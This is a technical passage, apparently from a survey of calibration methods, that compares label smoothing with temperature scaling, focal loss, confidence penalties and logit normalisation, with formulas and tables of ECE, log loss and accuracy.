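Smoothing removed at least half of the calibration error in each case, and temperature scaling removed slightly more. Müller and colleagues did not tune α extensively on ImageNet, so a better value might have narrowed the gap there. All three networks were overconfident without smoothing, which is when its pull toward lower confidence should help.

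The CIFAR-100 result shows that a network can be much less confident on new images than on its training images. A network that fits the targets at α = 0.05 has a confidence of 0.95 on its training images, while accuracy on new images was about 72%. If the network had been as confident on new images as on its training images, its ECE would have been about 0.23 instead of 0.024. Müller and colleagues found the reason by plotting the features in the network's second-to-last layer. Training images of one class formed a tight cluster, but validation images spread out from it towards the other classes, so their confidences covered a full range. The tight clusters also lose information about how each image resembles other classes, which harms distillation (training one network on another's outputs) and selective classification.

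Better calibration explains only part of the BLEU gain from label smoothing in translation. When Müller and colleagues raised the temperature of the Transformer trained on hard labels, its BLEU score improved slightly but stayed below that of the smoothed network. The hard-label network also had a lower log loss than the smoothed one at every temperature they tried. The smoothed network can have a low ECE despite its worse log loss because ECE depends only on the top token, whereas smoothing also gives probability to thousands of tokens that could not come next. *Calibrated Language Models and How to Find Them with Label Smoothing* (2025) later applied the method to fine-tuning language models.

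### Networks that need little correction

A more recent comparison includes models that were already fairly well calibrated. Horowitz and Gal (2026), in *Neighborhood Smoothing for Calibration*, trained classifiers with hard and smoothed labels in 11 settings covering images, text and tabular data. The table shows eight of these settings, ordered by ECE with hard labels. Covertype is a tabular dataset whose classes are types of forest.

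| Setting | ECE, hard | ECE, smoothed | Log loss, hard | Log loss, smoothed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, WideResNet | 0.082 | 0.034 | 0.879 | 0.839 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-50 | 0.059 | 0.014 | 0.878 | 0.897 |
| Tiny-ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 0.058 | 0.046 | 1.470 | 1.482 |
| 20 News, text network | 0.057 | 0.023 | 0.813 | 0.641 |
| Amazon reviews, two classes | 0.031 | 0.042 | 0.225 | 0.223 |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet | 0.028 | 0.016 | 0.197 | 0.184 |
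| CIFAR-10, ResNet-50 | 0.025 | 0.040 | 0.207 | 0.229 |
| Covertype, small network | 0.011 | 0.032 | 0.252 | 0.277 |

Smoothing lowered ECE in all five settings where it had been above 0.05. In the other six, it lowered ECE in three and raised it in three, almost tripling it on Covertype. We would expect this from a pull of roughly fixed strength. Horowitz and Gal allowed α to be 0.05 or 0.1 but not 0, so their tuning could not turn smoothing off where it was unnecessary.

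Smoothing can also change accuracy. On 20 News, accuracy rose from 77% to 83%, so the large drop in log loss there is not due to better calibration alone.

### Choosing α

Each value of α requires a new training run, so a practical search covers only a few values:

1. Train one network with α = 0 and others with values such as 0.05, 0.1 and 0.2.
2. Compute each network's log loss on held-out data, and keep the network with the lowest.
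3. Draw its reliability diagram. Points above the diagonal suggest a smaller α, and points below it a larger one.

If temperature scaling will follow, the loss to compare is the one after scaling, for the same reason as in early stopping.

Choosing α by ECE is risky because strong smoothing can lower ECE while making the predictions less informative. Horowitz and Gal measured this trade-off for their own method, which penalises a network for giving different predictions to similar inputs. Choosing its settings by ECE instead of log loss lowered test ECE by 0.0085 on average but raised test log loss by 0.017 nats. They found similar trade-offs among the methods they compared it with, which included label smoothing.

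ECE and log loss can also favour different networks. For the ResNet-50 on CIFAR-100, smoothing cut ECE by three quarters but raised log loss by 0.018 nats, with accuracy almost unchanged. Someone who needs only the confidence of the top answer might prefer the smoothed network, but the network trained on hard labels should be preferred when the probabilities of all 100 classes are used.

### Noisy labels

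Label smoothing looks like a poor remedy for wrong labels, since it is equivalent to adding more of them. Suppose there are two classes and a fraction e of the labels are flipped at random. A class with true frequency q then appears with frequency

$$(1-e)\,q + e\,(1-q) = (1-2e)\,q + e$$

which is what smoothing with α = 2e would produce. If 20% of labels are wrong, a model with ample data gives a photograph that certainly shows a cat a probability of only 0.80. Smoothing with α = 0.1 lowers it further, to 0.77.

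Wei, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *To Smooth or Not?*, used this equivalence to calculate how much smoothing noisy labels need. If α* is the best value for clean labels, then the noise and the smoothing together should have the same effect as α*:

$$(1-\alpha)(1-2e) = 1-\alpha^{*} \quad\Rightarrow\quad \alpha = \frac{\alpha^{*}-2e}{1-2e}$$

With α* = 0.1, the best α is 0 when 5% of labels are wrong and −0.5 when 20% are wrong. A negative α makes the target more extreme than a hard label. For example, α = −0.5 gives the target (1.25, −0.25).

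Lukasik and colleagues nevertheless found that ordinary, positive smoothing helps. They replaced 20% of the training labels with random ones and measured accuracy on clean test images. With α = 0.1, a ResNet-32 improved from 57.1% to 60.7% on CIFAR-100 and from 80.4% to 84.0% on CIFAR-10. On ImageNet the gain was smaller, from 70.9% to 71.6% at α = 0.2.

The calculation assumes enough data for the noise to average out, whereas these networks could memorise individual wrong labels. On mislabelled CIFAR-100 training images, smoothing with α = 0.2 cut the share for which the network predicted the wrong label it was given from 18% to 8%, and raised the share for which it predicted the true class from 40% to 53%. Lukasik and colleagues explain this by analogy with weight decay. They proved that in a linear classifier the pull towards the uniform distribution is weakest when all the weights are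 zero, so smoothing favours small weights. *On the Role of Label Noise in the Feature Learning Process* (2025) gives a theoretical reason why keeping the weights small could help. In a two-layer network, training fits the correctly labelled examples first and memorises the mislabelled ones later.

Wei and colleagues found that negative values of α worked better at higher noise levels. The table gives test accuracy for the best positive α and the best negative α.

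| Dataset | Wrong labels | Hard labels | Best positive α | Best negative α |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 20% | 85.1% | 88.9% | 88.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | 40% | 80.4% | 82.1% | 84.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | 60% | 75.3% | 74.2% | 77.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | 40% | 48.0% | 54.3% | 58.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | 60% | 38.1% | 41.6% | 46.5% |

Wei and colleagues tried six negative values and only three positive ones, which somewhat biases the comparison towards negative values. Training on negative targets is also less stable, and they sometimes had to start from a network already trained with ordinary cross-entropy.

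These gains in accuracy don't imply better calibration. With a negative α, the loss has no lower limit, so it rewards ever larger logits even more strongly than hard labels do, and Wei and colleagues note that it can also make wrong predictions more confident. Positive smoothing can lower confidence too much. In the experiments by Lukasik and colleagues, the ECE of the ResNet-32 on CIFAR-100 was 0.111 with hard labels, 0.108 at α = 0.1 and 0.156 at α = 0.2. The small drop at α = 0.1 could easily be chance, but the rise at α = 0.2 is large. Accuracy kept improving at values of α well above the noise rate, so the best α for accuracy was too high for calibration.

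*How Much Noise Can BERT Handle?* (2026) tested α values from 0 to 0.2 on a language model trained on noisy labels to predict sentence difficulty. An α of 0.1 worked best. Hard labels (α = 0) left the model overconfident, and values of 0.15 or more made its predictions worse.

### Smoothing some classes or examples more than others

Uniform smoothing gives a cat photograph the same small probability of showing a truck as of showing a dog. Tang and colleagues describe distillation as a form of smoothing that instead favours similar classes, because the network that supplies the targets gives those classes more probability. They also built targets from the similarities between classes alone, which improved the trained network's accuracy, but they did not measure calibration.

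Other methods vary α from one example to the next, but their designers disagree about which examples need the most smoothing. *Variational Learning Induces Adaptive Label Smoothing* (2025) describes two approaches. One smooths most where the network's prediction has low entropy, which counters overconfidence wherever it appears. The other smooths most near the boundary between classes, where predictions usually have high entropy, to try to match the real uncertainty of the label. This would also avoid the bias on easy inputs, but it requires knowing which inputs are ambiguous. The paper itself proposes learning a distribution over each weight instead of a single value, which smooths each example by a different amount without a hand-designed rule.

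Two other methods estimate how much smoothing is needed during training. *CaliMatch* (2025), designed for partly labeled datasets, sets the amount from the network's accuracy at each level of confidence. *FedLAS* (2026) uses the size of an example's feature vector to approximate confidence and adjusts the target to counter both underconfidence and overconfidence. It reports better calibration than earlier methods, though the result depends on how well feature size tracks confidence.

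A simpler change is label relaxation, which *Unification and Optimization of Robust Supervised Learning* (2026) traces to Lienen and Hüllermeier (2021). It gives zero loss to any prediction that leaves a total probability of at most α for the other classes. With α = 0.1, a confidence of 0.97 has zero loss, whereas ordinary smoothing with ten classes would lower it to 0.91. The network is therefore free to be more certain about some inputs than others, which neither hard nor smoothed labels allow.

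Margin-based label smoothing, which Liu and colleagues proposed in 2022, penalises a logit only when it is below the largest one by more than a chosen margin. In Horowitz and Gal's comparison it gave a lower ECE than hard labels in all 11 settings, including the three where uniform smoothing had raised it. On Covertype the ECE was 0.005, compared with 0.011 for hard labels and 0.032 for uniform smoothing. Its tuning had an advantage because the penalty strength could be set to zero, which leaves ordinary cross-entropy. Uniform smoothing sometimes did better where overconfidence was large. For the ResNet-50 on CIFAR-100, its ECE was 0.014, compared with 0.038 for the margin-based version.

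## What label smoothing damages

Label smoothing can improve a network's calibration, as measured by ECE, and still make its confidences separate right answers from wrong ones less well. This harms selective classification, in which a system answers only when the network's confidence exceeds a threshold and passes all other cases to a person. The operator can set the threshold at any level, so only the order of the confidences matters.

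### Selective classification

Coverage is the share of cases the system answers, and risk is the error rate among those answers. Raising the threshold lowers coverage and should also lower risk.

Xia, Laurent and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Understanding Why Label Smoothing Degrades Selective Classification*, trained a ResNet-50 and a small Vision Transformer on ImageNet. They also trained DeepLabV3+, which classifies every pixel of an image, on Cityscapes street scenes. For each network they varied only α. They left out Mixup and similar methods, which also change the labels.

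Smoothing slightly lowered the error rate when the networks answered every case. As they answered fewer cases, the smoothed networks did worse than those trained on hard labels, and a larger α did more harm. To keep errors to at most 1% of accepted answers, every smoothed ImageNet network had to reject almost every case. In one street scene, both versions of DeepLabV3+ mistook part of a sidewalk for road, but the smoothed version was extremely confident in this mistake and the other was much less so.

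Unfamiliar images made the problem worse. Xia and colleagues mixed 40,000 ImageNet photographs with 50,889 sketches of the same classes and accepted the most confident 10% of predictions, or 9,088. The table shows how many of those predictions were wrong.

| Training | ResNet-50, all errors | ResNet-50, errors on sketches | Transformer, all errors | Transformer, errors on sketches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
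| Hard labels | 168 | 74 | 125 | 35 |
| α = 0.1 | 470 | 296 | 260 | 102 |
| α = 0.2 | 774 | 549 | 357 | 161 |
| α = 0.3 | 905 | 647 | 548 | 294 |

The ResNet-50's risk rose from 1.8% with hard labels to 10.0% with label smoothing at α = 0.3. Smaller experiments on CIFAR-100, film reviews and tabular data also showed damage, though it was milder on the tabular data.

An invented example shows how this can happen while calibration improves. Two networks each answer 100 questions and get 80 right.

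| Network | Answers | Confidence | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard labels | 50 more confident | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Hard labels | 50 less confident | 0.85 | 0.60 |
| Smoothed labels | 50 more confident | 0.85 | 0.86 |
| Smoothed labels | 50 less confident | 0.75 | 0.74 |

Label smoothing lowers ECE from 0.13 to 0.01. But if a system answers only the half of the inputs it is most confident about, it makes no errors with the hard-label network and seven with the smoothed one. With two classes, smoothing also raises the refinement error from 0.34 to 0.49 nats, and no temperature can reverse this increase.

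### Why the ranking gets worse

A network that fits the smoothed targets perfectly would keep its confidences in the right order, because the bias towards the uniform distribution never reverses the order of any two. Xia and colleagues' explanation therefore depends on real networks fitting some inputs better than others.

The gradient on each logit is the prediction minus the target. If q_k is the true frequency of class k for a given input, smoothing changes the average gradient by

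$$\big[p_k - (1-\alpha)q_k - \tfrac{\alpha}{K}\big] - \big[p_k - q_k\big] = \alpha q_k - \frac{\alpha}{K}$$

The term α/K is the same for every logit, so it doesn't change the softmax output. For the predicted class, q_k is the probability that the prediction is right. Training moves against the gradient, so smoothing pushes the top logit down by α times that probability.

Suppose a network gives two photographs the same confidence, but its answer is 95% likely to be right on the first and 40% likely on the second. With α = 0.1, smoothing adds a downward push on the top logit of 0.095 for the first photograph and 0.04 for the second. It therefore reduces confidence more for the answer that is more likely to be right.

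Measurements on new images fit this account. Among predictions with the same confidence, networks trained with label smoothing had higher top logits on average for wrong answers than for right ones. In networks trained on hard labels, these averages were about equal. The evidence is indirect because the account concerns gradients during training, while the measurements come from fully trained networks.

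Smoothing also cannot teach a network which inputs are ambiguous, because every smoothed target has the same entropy. *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions* (2026) measured how well the entropy of models' predictions ranked items by uncertainty. The correlation was 0.487 with hard labels and between 0.446 and 0.489 with smoothing, depending on its strength. In that experiment, smoothing left the ranking about the same or slightly worse.

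### Logit normalisation

Cattelan and Silva proposed a remedy in 2024 that needs no retraining. It replaces the confidence with a different score:

$$s = \frac{\max_k v_k}{\big(\sum_k |v_k|^p\big)^{1/p}}, \qquad v_k = z_k - \bar{z}$$

where z̄ is the average logit. Xia and colleagues tried whole numbers from 1 to 8 for p and kept the one that gave the lowest average risk over all coverages on validation data.

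Suppose two ImageNet predictions both have a confidence of 0.85. The two largest logits are 10 and 8 in the first prediction, and 12 and 10.25 in the second. The other 998 logits in each are 0. With p = 5, the first prediction scores 0.945 and the second 0.928, so the second drops in the ranking because its top logit is larger. In a smoothed network, the second prediction is also more likely to be wrong.

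Normalisation brought the smoothed networks' risk close to that of the hard-label networks across the range of coverages. The smoothed networks kept their slightly lower error rate at full coverage, because the score does not change any predictions. Normalisation made little difference to the hard-label networks, whose top logits add almost no information about errors beyond the confidence. The score is not a probability, so a system that also reports confidences must still calibrate them separately.

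### Distillation

In distillation, a small network, the student, learns from the output probabilities of a larger one, the teacher. These probabilities contain information that hard labels lack. A teacher might give a handwritten 2 a probability of one in a million of being a 3 and one in a billion of being a 7, which shows that this 2 looks more like a 3 than a 7. Probabilities this small barely affect the student's loss, so engineers often raise the temperature of both networks. At T = 4, the two probabilities become about 0.03 and 0.005.

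Müller and colleagues found that smoothing can make a teacher more accurate but its students less accurate. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, a teacher trained on hard labels with dropout (randomly switching off parts of the network during training) had an error rate of 0.67%, and its student 0.74%. A teacher trained with smoothing instead of dropout had an error rate of 0.59%, but its student's was 0.91%. Since the teachers differed in dropout as well as smoothing, this comparison does not isolate the effect of smoothing. A second experiment, on CIFAR-10, varied only the amount of smoothing, α. Students of smoothed teachers were no more accurate, and sometimes less accurate, than students trained on smoothed labels without a teacher.

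The explanation lies in how smoothing arranges the network's features. The last layer has a weight vector w_k for each class. If these vectors have similar lengths, the logit of class k is higher the closer the feature vector x is to w_k:

$$\lVert x - w_k \rVert^2 = \lVert x \rVert^2 - 2\,x \cdot w_k + \lVert w_k \rVert^2$$

The smoothed loss is lowest when all the wrong classes have equal logits, so training moves each image's representation close to its own class's weight vector and equally far from all the others. A 2 that resembles a 3 then has the same representation as one that resembles a 7, and a student network trained on this network's outputs cannot learn the difference.

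Müller and colleagues estimated this loss of information for 600 training images from two classes. The difference between the two classes' logits could carry at most log 600, or 6.4 nats, of information about which image was the input. Late in training, the estimate for a teacher trained with label smoothing fell to just above log 2, or 0.69 nats, which is the amount the class label alone provides.

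Shen, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Is Label Smoothing Truly Incompatible with Knowledge Distillation*, disputed that this harms students in general. They agreed that smoothing erases information, but argued that it also moves similar classes, such as toy and miniature poodles, further apart, which helps the student with the hardest distinctions. With a ResNet-50 teacher on ImageNet, smoothing the teacher's labels raised the accuracy of a ResNet-18 student from 71.4% to 71.8% and that of a ResNet-50 student from 76.3% to 77.1%. The gains on photographs of 200 bird species were larger, at 1.3 and 1.4 percentage points, but the teacher's accuracy had also risen by 1.6 points.

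Chandrasegaran, Tran and colleagues (2022) argued in *Revisiting Label Smoothing and Knowledge Distillation Compatibility* that temperature explains the disagreement. Shen and colleagues had used a temperature of 1. The table shows the accuracy of students with ResNet-50 teachers. MobileNetV2 is a compact network for phones.

| Student and dataset | T = 1, hard-label teacher | T = 1, smoothed teacher | T = 3, hard-label teacher | T = 3, smoothed teacher |
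|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, ImageNet | 71.5% | 71.6% | 69.6% | 66.6% |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 76.5% | 77.0% | 75.4% | 75.8% |
| ResNet-18, birds | 80.2% | 80.9% | 80.8% | 78.2% |
| ResNet-50, birds | 82.9% | 83.7% | 82.1% | 82.1% |
| MobileNetV2, birds | 81.1% | 81.7% | 81.3% | 79.0% |

At T = 1, the smoothed teacher was at least as good as the unsmoothed one in every row. At T = 3, it was 2 to 3 points worse for the smaller students but no worse for the ResNet-50. Chandrasegaran and colleagues think this happens because a higher temperature raises the targets for similar classes but leaves those for unrelated classes negligible. This pulls the student's features for similar classes back together and cancels the separation that smoothing had created. They recommend distilling from smoothed teachers at T = 1.

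Temperature explains only part of Müller and colleagues' results. Their MNIST student learned to match the teacher's logits by squared error, which is equivalent to using a high temperature, so its poor result is consistent with that explanation. But their CIFAR-10 experiments with smoothed teachers used T = 1, and the students still gained no advantage.

### Neural collapse

The tight clusters are an extreme form of a pattern called neural collapse, which Papyan and colleagues described in 2020. Late in training, the features of each class move towards their average, and the class averages spread out until they are all equally far apart, so with three classes they form an equilateral triangle.

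In *Cross Entropy versus Label Smoothing*, Guo, Ross and colleagues (2024) trained ResNets for 800 epochs on three image datasets and found that smoothing with α = 0.05 made both parts of the collapse faster and more complete. Only the smoothed loss directly rewards equal probabilities for the wrong classes, which favours equal distances.

They also solved a simplified model in which training can place the features anywhere, subject to a penalty on the size of the features and weights. At the minimum, the correct logit leads each of the others by

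$$\log\left(\frac{K}{\alpha + c} - K + 1\right)$$

where c is proportional to the strength of the penalty. In this model, weight decay limits the lead in exactly the same way as extra smoothing would. With ten classes and c = 0.05, the lead is 5.3 for hard labels and 4.5 for α = 0.05.

Smoothing reduces confidence by shrinking the weights and features, but it also tightens the clusters. Misclassified test images then lie close to the average of the wrong class, so the network is more confident in those errors. Temperature scaling can rescale the logits but cannot move an image out of the wrong cluster. The table shows ECE before and after scaling. STL-10 is another set of photographs in ten classes.

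| Dataset | Hard labels | Hard labels, scaled | Smoothed | Smoothed, scaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.051 | 0.014 (T = 1.4) | 0.038 | 0.019 (T = 0.9) |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.099 | 0.056 (T = 1.3) | 0.067 | 0.065 (T = 1.1) |
| STL-10 | 0.105 | 0.013 (T = 1.5) | 0.125 | 0.021 (T = 0.6) |

After scaling, the network trained on hard labels had the lower ECE on all three datasets. The differences were at most 0.01, and the experiment does not show that the tighter clusters caused them.

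### Changing the harmful term

Zhou, Li and colleagues (2025), in *MaxSup*, traced the overconfidence on misclassified examples to one part of the smoothed loss. Smoothing adds a penalty to ordinary cross-entropy, which they split according to whether each logit is below or above the correct one, z_t:

$$\alpha\,(z_t - \bar{z}) \;=\; \frac{\alpha}{K}\sum_{z_k < z_t}(z_t - z_k) \;+\; \frac{\alpha}{K}\sum_{z_k > z_t}(z_t - z_k)$$

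The sum over lower logits penalizes large leads by the correct class. The sum over higher logits is zero when the network is right. When the network is wrong, this sum is negative and falls further as the wrong answer's lead grows, so it rewards the error. A modified loss called MaxSup replaces z_t in the penalty with the largest logit, which lowers the network's top logit whether its answer is right or wrong.

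The reward is small compared with the rest of the loss. Suppose the photograph with logits of 4, 1 and 0 for cat, dog and fox shows a fox. The gradient on the cat logit minus the gradient on the fox logit measures how strongly training closes the gap between them. This difference is 1.92 with hard labels, 1.82 with smoothing at α = 0.1 and 2.02 with MaxSup. Smoothing reduces the difference by α, which slows the correction of an error but never reverses it.

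In a test on DeiT-Small, a compact Vision Transformer, ImageNet accuracy was 74.2% with hard labels and 75.9% with smoothing. Using only the sum over higher logits lowered it to 73.6%. Using only the sum over lower logits gave 76.0%, so removing the harmful part from ordinary smoothing hardly changed accuracy. MaxSup reached 76.1%. The differences were larger on other measures:

| Measure | Hard labels | Smoothing | MaxSup |
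|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet accuracy, ResNet-50 | 76.4% | 76.9% | 77.7% |
| Spread of features within a class, ResNet-50 | 0.331 | 0.254 | 0.300 |
| Accuracy when reusing the features on CIFAR-10 | 81.4% | 74.6% | 81.0% |
| ECE, corrupted CIFAR-10 | 0.260 | 0.158 | 0.145 |
| Log loss, corrupted CIFAR-10 | 1.82 | 1.48 | 1.77 |

MaxSup's clearest advantage is in the third row. When Zhou and colleagues froze the network and trained a new linear layer on its features for a different task, ordinary smoothing lowered the score by almost 7 points, and MaxSup avoided nearly all of that drop. The evidence on calibration is mixed: the two methods' ECEs on corrupted images differ by less than the variation between runs, and MaxSup improved log loss by less than half as much as ordinary smoothing did.

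### How to detect the damage

ECE and the reliability diagram cannot show whether label smoothing has made confidence worse at ranking correct predictions above wrong ones. One can check by sorting held-out predictions by confidence and calculating the error rate among the top 10%, 20% and so on. If the application has an error limit, the figure to find is the largest coverage (the share of predictions accepted) that meets it. A strict limit requires a large test set, because few accepted predictions will be wrong and an error rate based on a few errors is imprecise.

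The best comparison is with the same network trained on hard labels, but for a downloaded model that version is often unavailable. Xia and colleagues note that papers often don't mention smoothing because it is so common on ImageNet, and that many public classifiers with high accuracy but poor selective classification were trained with it. Logit normalisation is a quick check. If it greatly reduces errors among the most confident answers, smoothing is a likely cause, and the normalised score also corrects the problem. Another sign of smoothing is that wrong answers have larger top logits than right answers with the same confidence.

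For distillation, the reliable test is to train a small student from each teacher, at T = 1 and at a higher temperature, and compare the students' accuracy. The teacher's own accuracy predicts theirs poorly. Shen and colleagues suggest measuring how much the teacher's probabilities vary among images of the same class, since a drop indicates erased information. But a small drop does not mean that the students will be less accurate. This variance fell from 0.322 to 0.311 for their ResNet-50, yet its students improved.

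Damage to the features matters only if someone will reuse them for another task. One can measure the damage directly by freezing the network and training a linear layer on a sample from that task, as Zhou and colleagues did. This takes far less compute than retraining the whole network.

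## Other training losses that raise entropy, and whether they add to temperature scaling

Label smoothing is one of several changes to the training loss that make a network's predictions less extreme. Other losses penalise low entropy directly, weaken the gradient on examples the network already gets right, or limit the size of the logits. All of them can lower ECE without a calibration set. Temperature scaling needs a calibration set, but it also lowers ECE, with little extra computation. When a calibration set is available, a new loss is therefore worth using only if the resulting network is still better than one trained with ordinary cross-entropy after temperature scaling is applied to both.

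### The confidence penalty

Pereyra, Tucker and colleagues (2017), in *Regularizing Neural Networks by Penalizing Confident Output Distributions*, subtracted a multiple of the prediction's entropy from cross-entropy:

$$L = -\log p_t - \beta\, H(p)$$

Here p_t is the probability of the correct class and β sets the strength of the penalty. The entropy equals log K minus KL(p‖u), where u is the uniform distribution, so subtracting it amounts to adding β times KL(p‖u). Label smoothing adds a multiple of KL(u‖p), with the two distributions in the opposite order:

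$$\mathrm{KL}(u\,\|\,p) = -\log K - \frac{1}{K}\sum_k \log p_k, \qquad \mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,u) = \log K + \sum_k p_k \log p_k$$

The smoothing term grows without limit as the predicted probability of any class approaches 0, whereas the confidence penalty's term never exceeds log K, even if the network gives a class zero probability.

The two terms also differ in which logit they push up most. For the photograph with logits of 4, 1 and 0 for cat, dog and fox, the smoothing term pushes the dog logit up with a force of 0.29 and the fox logit with 0.32. The confidence penalty pushes them up with forces of 0.13 and 0.07, because its force on a logit is p_k(−log p_k − H), which approaches zero for very unlikely classes. It therefore raises entropy mainly by moving probability to the second most likely class.

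Like smoothing, the confidence penalty gives the loss a minimum at finite logits. If the correct logit exceeds all the others by the same amount d, setting the derivative to zero gives d = 1/(βp_t), or roughly 1/β when the network is confident. With β = 0.1 and ten classes, d is about 10 and the confidence is 0.9996 at the minimum, so the penalty hardly limits confidence.

In *The Devil is in the Margin* (Liu, Ben Ayed and colleagues, 2022), this setting lowered ECE on CIFAR-10 from 0.059 to 0.030 for a ResNet-50, but only from 0.057 to 0.054 for a ResNet-101.

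Pereyra and colleagues measured error rates and perplexity, not calibration. On Penn Treebank, a collection of newspaper text, the penalty lowered a language model's test perplexity from 78.4 to 74.7, an improvement of about 0.05 nats per word. Label smoothing lowered it to 76.6. In translation, neither method did much to improve a network that already used dropout.

### Focal loss

Focal loss, which Lin and colleagues introduced in 2017 for detecting objects in images, multiplies the cross-entropy by a factor that shrinks as the prediction improves:

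$$L_{\text{focal}} = -(1-p_t)^{\gamma}\log p_t$$

With γ = 0 it is ordinary cross-entropy. Mukhoti and colleagues, who proposed it for calibration, showed that it multiplies the cross-entropy gradient by

$$g(p_t,\gamma) = (1-p_t)^{\gamma} - \gamma\, p_t\,(1-p_t)^{\gamma-1}\log p_t$$

The table shows the effect on the correct logit for γ = 3.

| Probability of the correct class | Cross-entropy gradient | Factor | Focal gradient |
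|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | −0.90 | 1.29 | −1.16 |
| 0.25 | −0.75 | 1.01 | −0.76 |
| 0.50 | −0.50 | 0.38 | −0.19 |
| 0.90 | −0.10 | 0.004 | −0.0004 |

Focal loss speeds up learning on examples the network gets badly wrong and almost stops it on those it gets right with high confidence. If its parameter γ is too large, learning stops too early. Mukhoti and colleagues found that at γ = 7 or more, the factor by which focal loss multiplies the cross-entropy gradient is already close to zero when the correct class has a probability of about 0.5.

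They also related focal loss to entropy through an inequality:

$$L_{\text{focal}} \;\ge\; \mathrm{KL}(y\,\|\,p) - \gamma\,H(p)$$

where y is the hard label. Kimura and Naganuma (2024), in *Geometric Insights into Focal Loss*, give a short proof. For γ of at least 1, Bernoulli's inequality says that (1 − p_t)^γ is at least 1 − γp_t. Multiplying both sides by −log p_t gives

$$L_{\text{focal}} \;\ge\; -\log p_t - \gamma\,(-p_t\log p_t)$$

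With a hard label, the first term on the right is the KL divergence. The bracketed expression is one of the terms in the entropy H(p), so it cannot exceed H(p).

The right side of the inequality is the confidence penalty with β = γ, but lowering the focal loss does not have to raise the entropy. With a hard label, the focal loss is still lowest when p_t is exactly 1, so it slows the growth of the logits without stopping it. In the earlier model with one weight and one training example, the margin grows like (log t)/(γ + 1) instead of log t. With γ = 3, it reaches about 3.0 after 10,000 units of training time and 4.1 after 1,000,000, compared with 9.2 and 13.8 under cross-entropy.

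### Focal loss as a hidden temperature

Focal loss is not a proper scoring rule, because predicting the true label frequencies does not minimise it when labels conflict. *Improving Calibration by Relating Focal Loss, Temperature Scaling, and Properness* (Komisarenko and Kull, 2024) gives the example of an input that occurs 100 times in the training set, labelled positive 80 times and negative 20 times. Cross-entropy is lowest when the predicted probability of a positive label is 0.8, while focal loss with γ = 2 is lowest at a little over 0.62.

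They proved that the focal loss at a prediction q equals the value of some proper loss at φ(q), where φ is a fixed curve that raises confidence. In the example, φ turns 0.62 into roughly 0.8. A network trained with focal loss therefore learns to output q when the right probability is φ(q).

With two classes, applying φ is close to multiplying the logit by 0.95γ + 0.85. Omitting φ is therefore much like dividing the correct logit by that number, so focal loss has a built-in temperature. With three or four classes, this temperature is lower and the approximation is less accurate, with errors of up to 8 percentage points at large γ.

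This explains why focal loss often gives good calibration without any correction. Networks trained with cross-entropy typically need a temperature of 2 to 2.5, and the usual values of γ reduce confidence by about as much as that temperature would. As with label smoothing, the reduction helps only if it matches the network's overconfidence.

Mukhoti and colleagues' experiments include a case where it did not match. The table gives ECE before and after temperature scaling. SST is a set of film reviews labelled positive or negative.

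| Network and dataset | Cross-entropy | Label smoothing, α = 0.05 | Focal loss, γ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, CIFAR-100 | 0.175 → 0.034 | 0.078 → 0.040 | 0.051 → 0.020 |
| DenseNet-121, CIFAR-100 | 0.210 → 0.043 | 0.129 → 0.075 | 0.042 → 0.013 |
| ResNet-50, CIFAR-10 | 0.044 → 0.014 | 0.030 → 0.017 | 0.015 → 0.014 |
| ResNet-50, Tiny-ImageNet | 0.153 → 0.055 | 0.152 → 0.065 | 0.019 → 0.019 |
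| Text network, 20 News | 0.179 → 0.024 | 0.048 → 0.025 | 0.087 → 0.035 |
| Tree-LSTM, SST | 0.074 → 0.026 | 0.048 → 0.041 | 0.161 → 0.018 |

On SST, focal loss more than doubled the uncorrected ECE, as the hidden-temperature account predicts. The network trained with cross-entropy needed a temperature of 1.8. With two classes and γ = 3, focal loss divides the logits by about 3.7, so the focal network should need a temperature of 1.8/3.7, or 0.49, which is close to the fitted value of 0.5.

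After temperature scaling, focal loss had a lower ECE than cross-entropy in 8 of the 11 combinations that Mukhoti and colleagues tested. A version of focal loss that uses γ = 5 when the correct class has a probability below 0.2, and γ = 3 otherwise, had a lower ECE than cross-entropy in all 11. Label smoothing had a higher ECE than cross-entropy in all 11, although its ECE had been lower in 10 of them before scaling.

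### Limits on the logits

Margin-based label smoothing adds a penalty only when a logit falls more than a margin m below the largest one:

$$L = -\log p_t + \lambda \sum_k \max\big(0,\; \max_j z_j - z_k - m\big)$$

Liu and colleagues argue that label smoothing, focal loss and the confidence penalty all push the gaps between logits towards zero, where every class is equally likely, and that a margin m removes this push for gaps smaller than m. They used a penalty weight of λ = 0.1 throughout and chose m = 6 for CIFAR-10. With ten classes, a top logit that leads every other by 6 gives a confidence of 0.978. The loss is ordinary cross-entropy until a gap exceeds 6. Once the top logit leads all the others by more than 6, the penalty pushes it down with a gradient of 0.9, while cross-entropy pushes it up with a gradient of at most about 0.02.

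On CIFAR-10, this lowered a ResNet-50's ECE from 0.059 to 0.012, compared with 0.028 for label smoothing. The result depends heavily on the choice of bins. With equal-mass bins, ECE fell from 0.058 to 0.032, compared with 0.039 for label smoothing. Liu and colleagues did not report results after temperature scaling.

A different approach removes the length of the logit vector from the loss altogether. Wei, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Mitigating Neural Network Overconfidence with Logit Normalization*, divide the logits by their own length during training:

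$$L = -\log \frac{e^{z_t/(\tau\lVert z\rVert)}}{\sum_k e^{z_k/(\tau\lVert z\rVert)}}$$

The vector that enters the softmax always has length 1/τ, which is 25 at their setting for CIFAR-10. The network can lower its loss only by turning the vector towards the correct class, because making it longer has no effect. (The score that Cattelan and Silva proposed for selective classification also divides by the size of the logits, but it does so after training and leaves the loss alone.)

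At test time, Wei and colleagues applied softmax to the raw logits, whose length the training loss did not control. On CIFAR-10 the average length was about 1.5, compared with 12.8 under cross-entropy. With ten classes, a logit vector of length 1.5 can give a confidence of at most about 0.35. The network was right on about 95% of images, so its confidence was far too low and its ECE was very large.

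| Dataset | Cross-entropy, before → after scaling | Logit normalisation, before → after scaling |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.032 → 0.007 | 0.670 → 0.004 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.117 → 0.022 | 0.705 → 0.017 |

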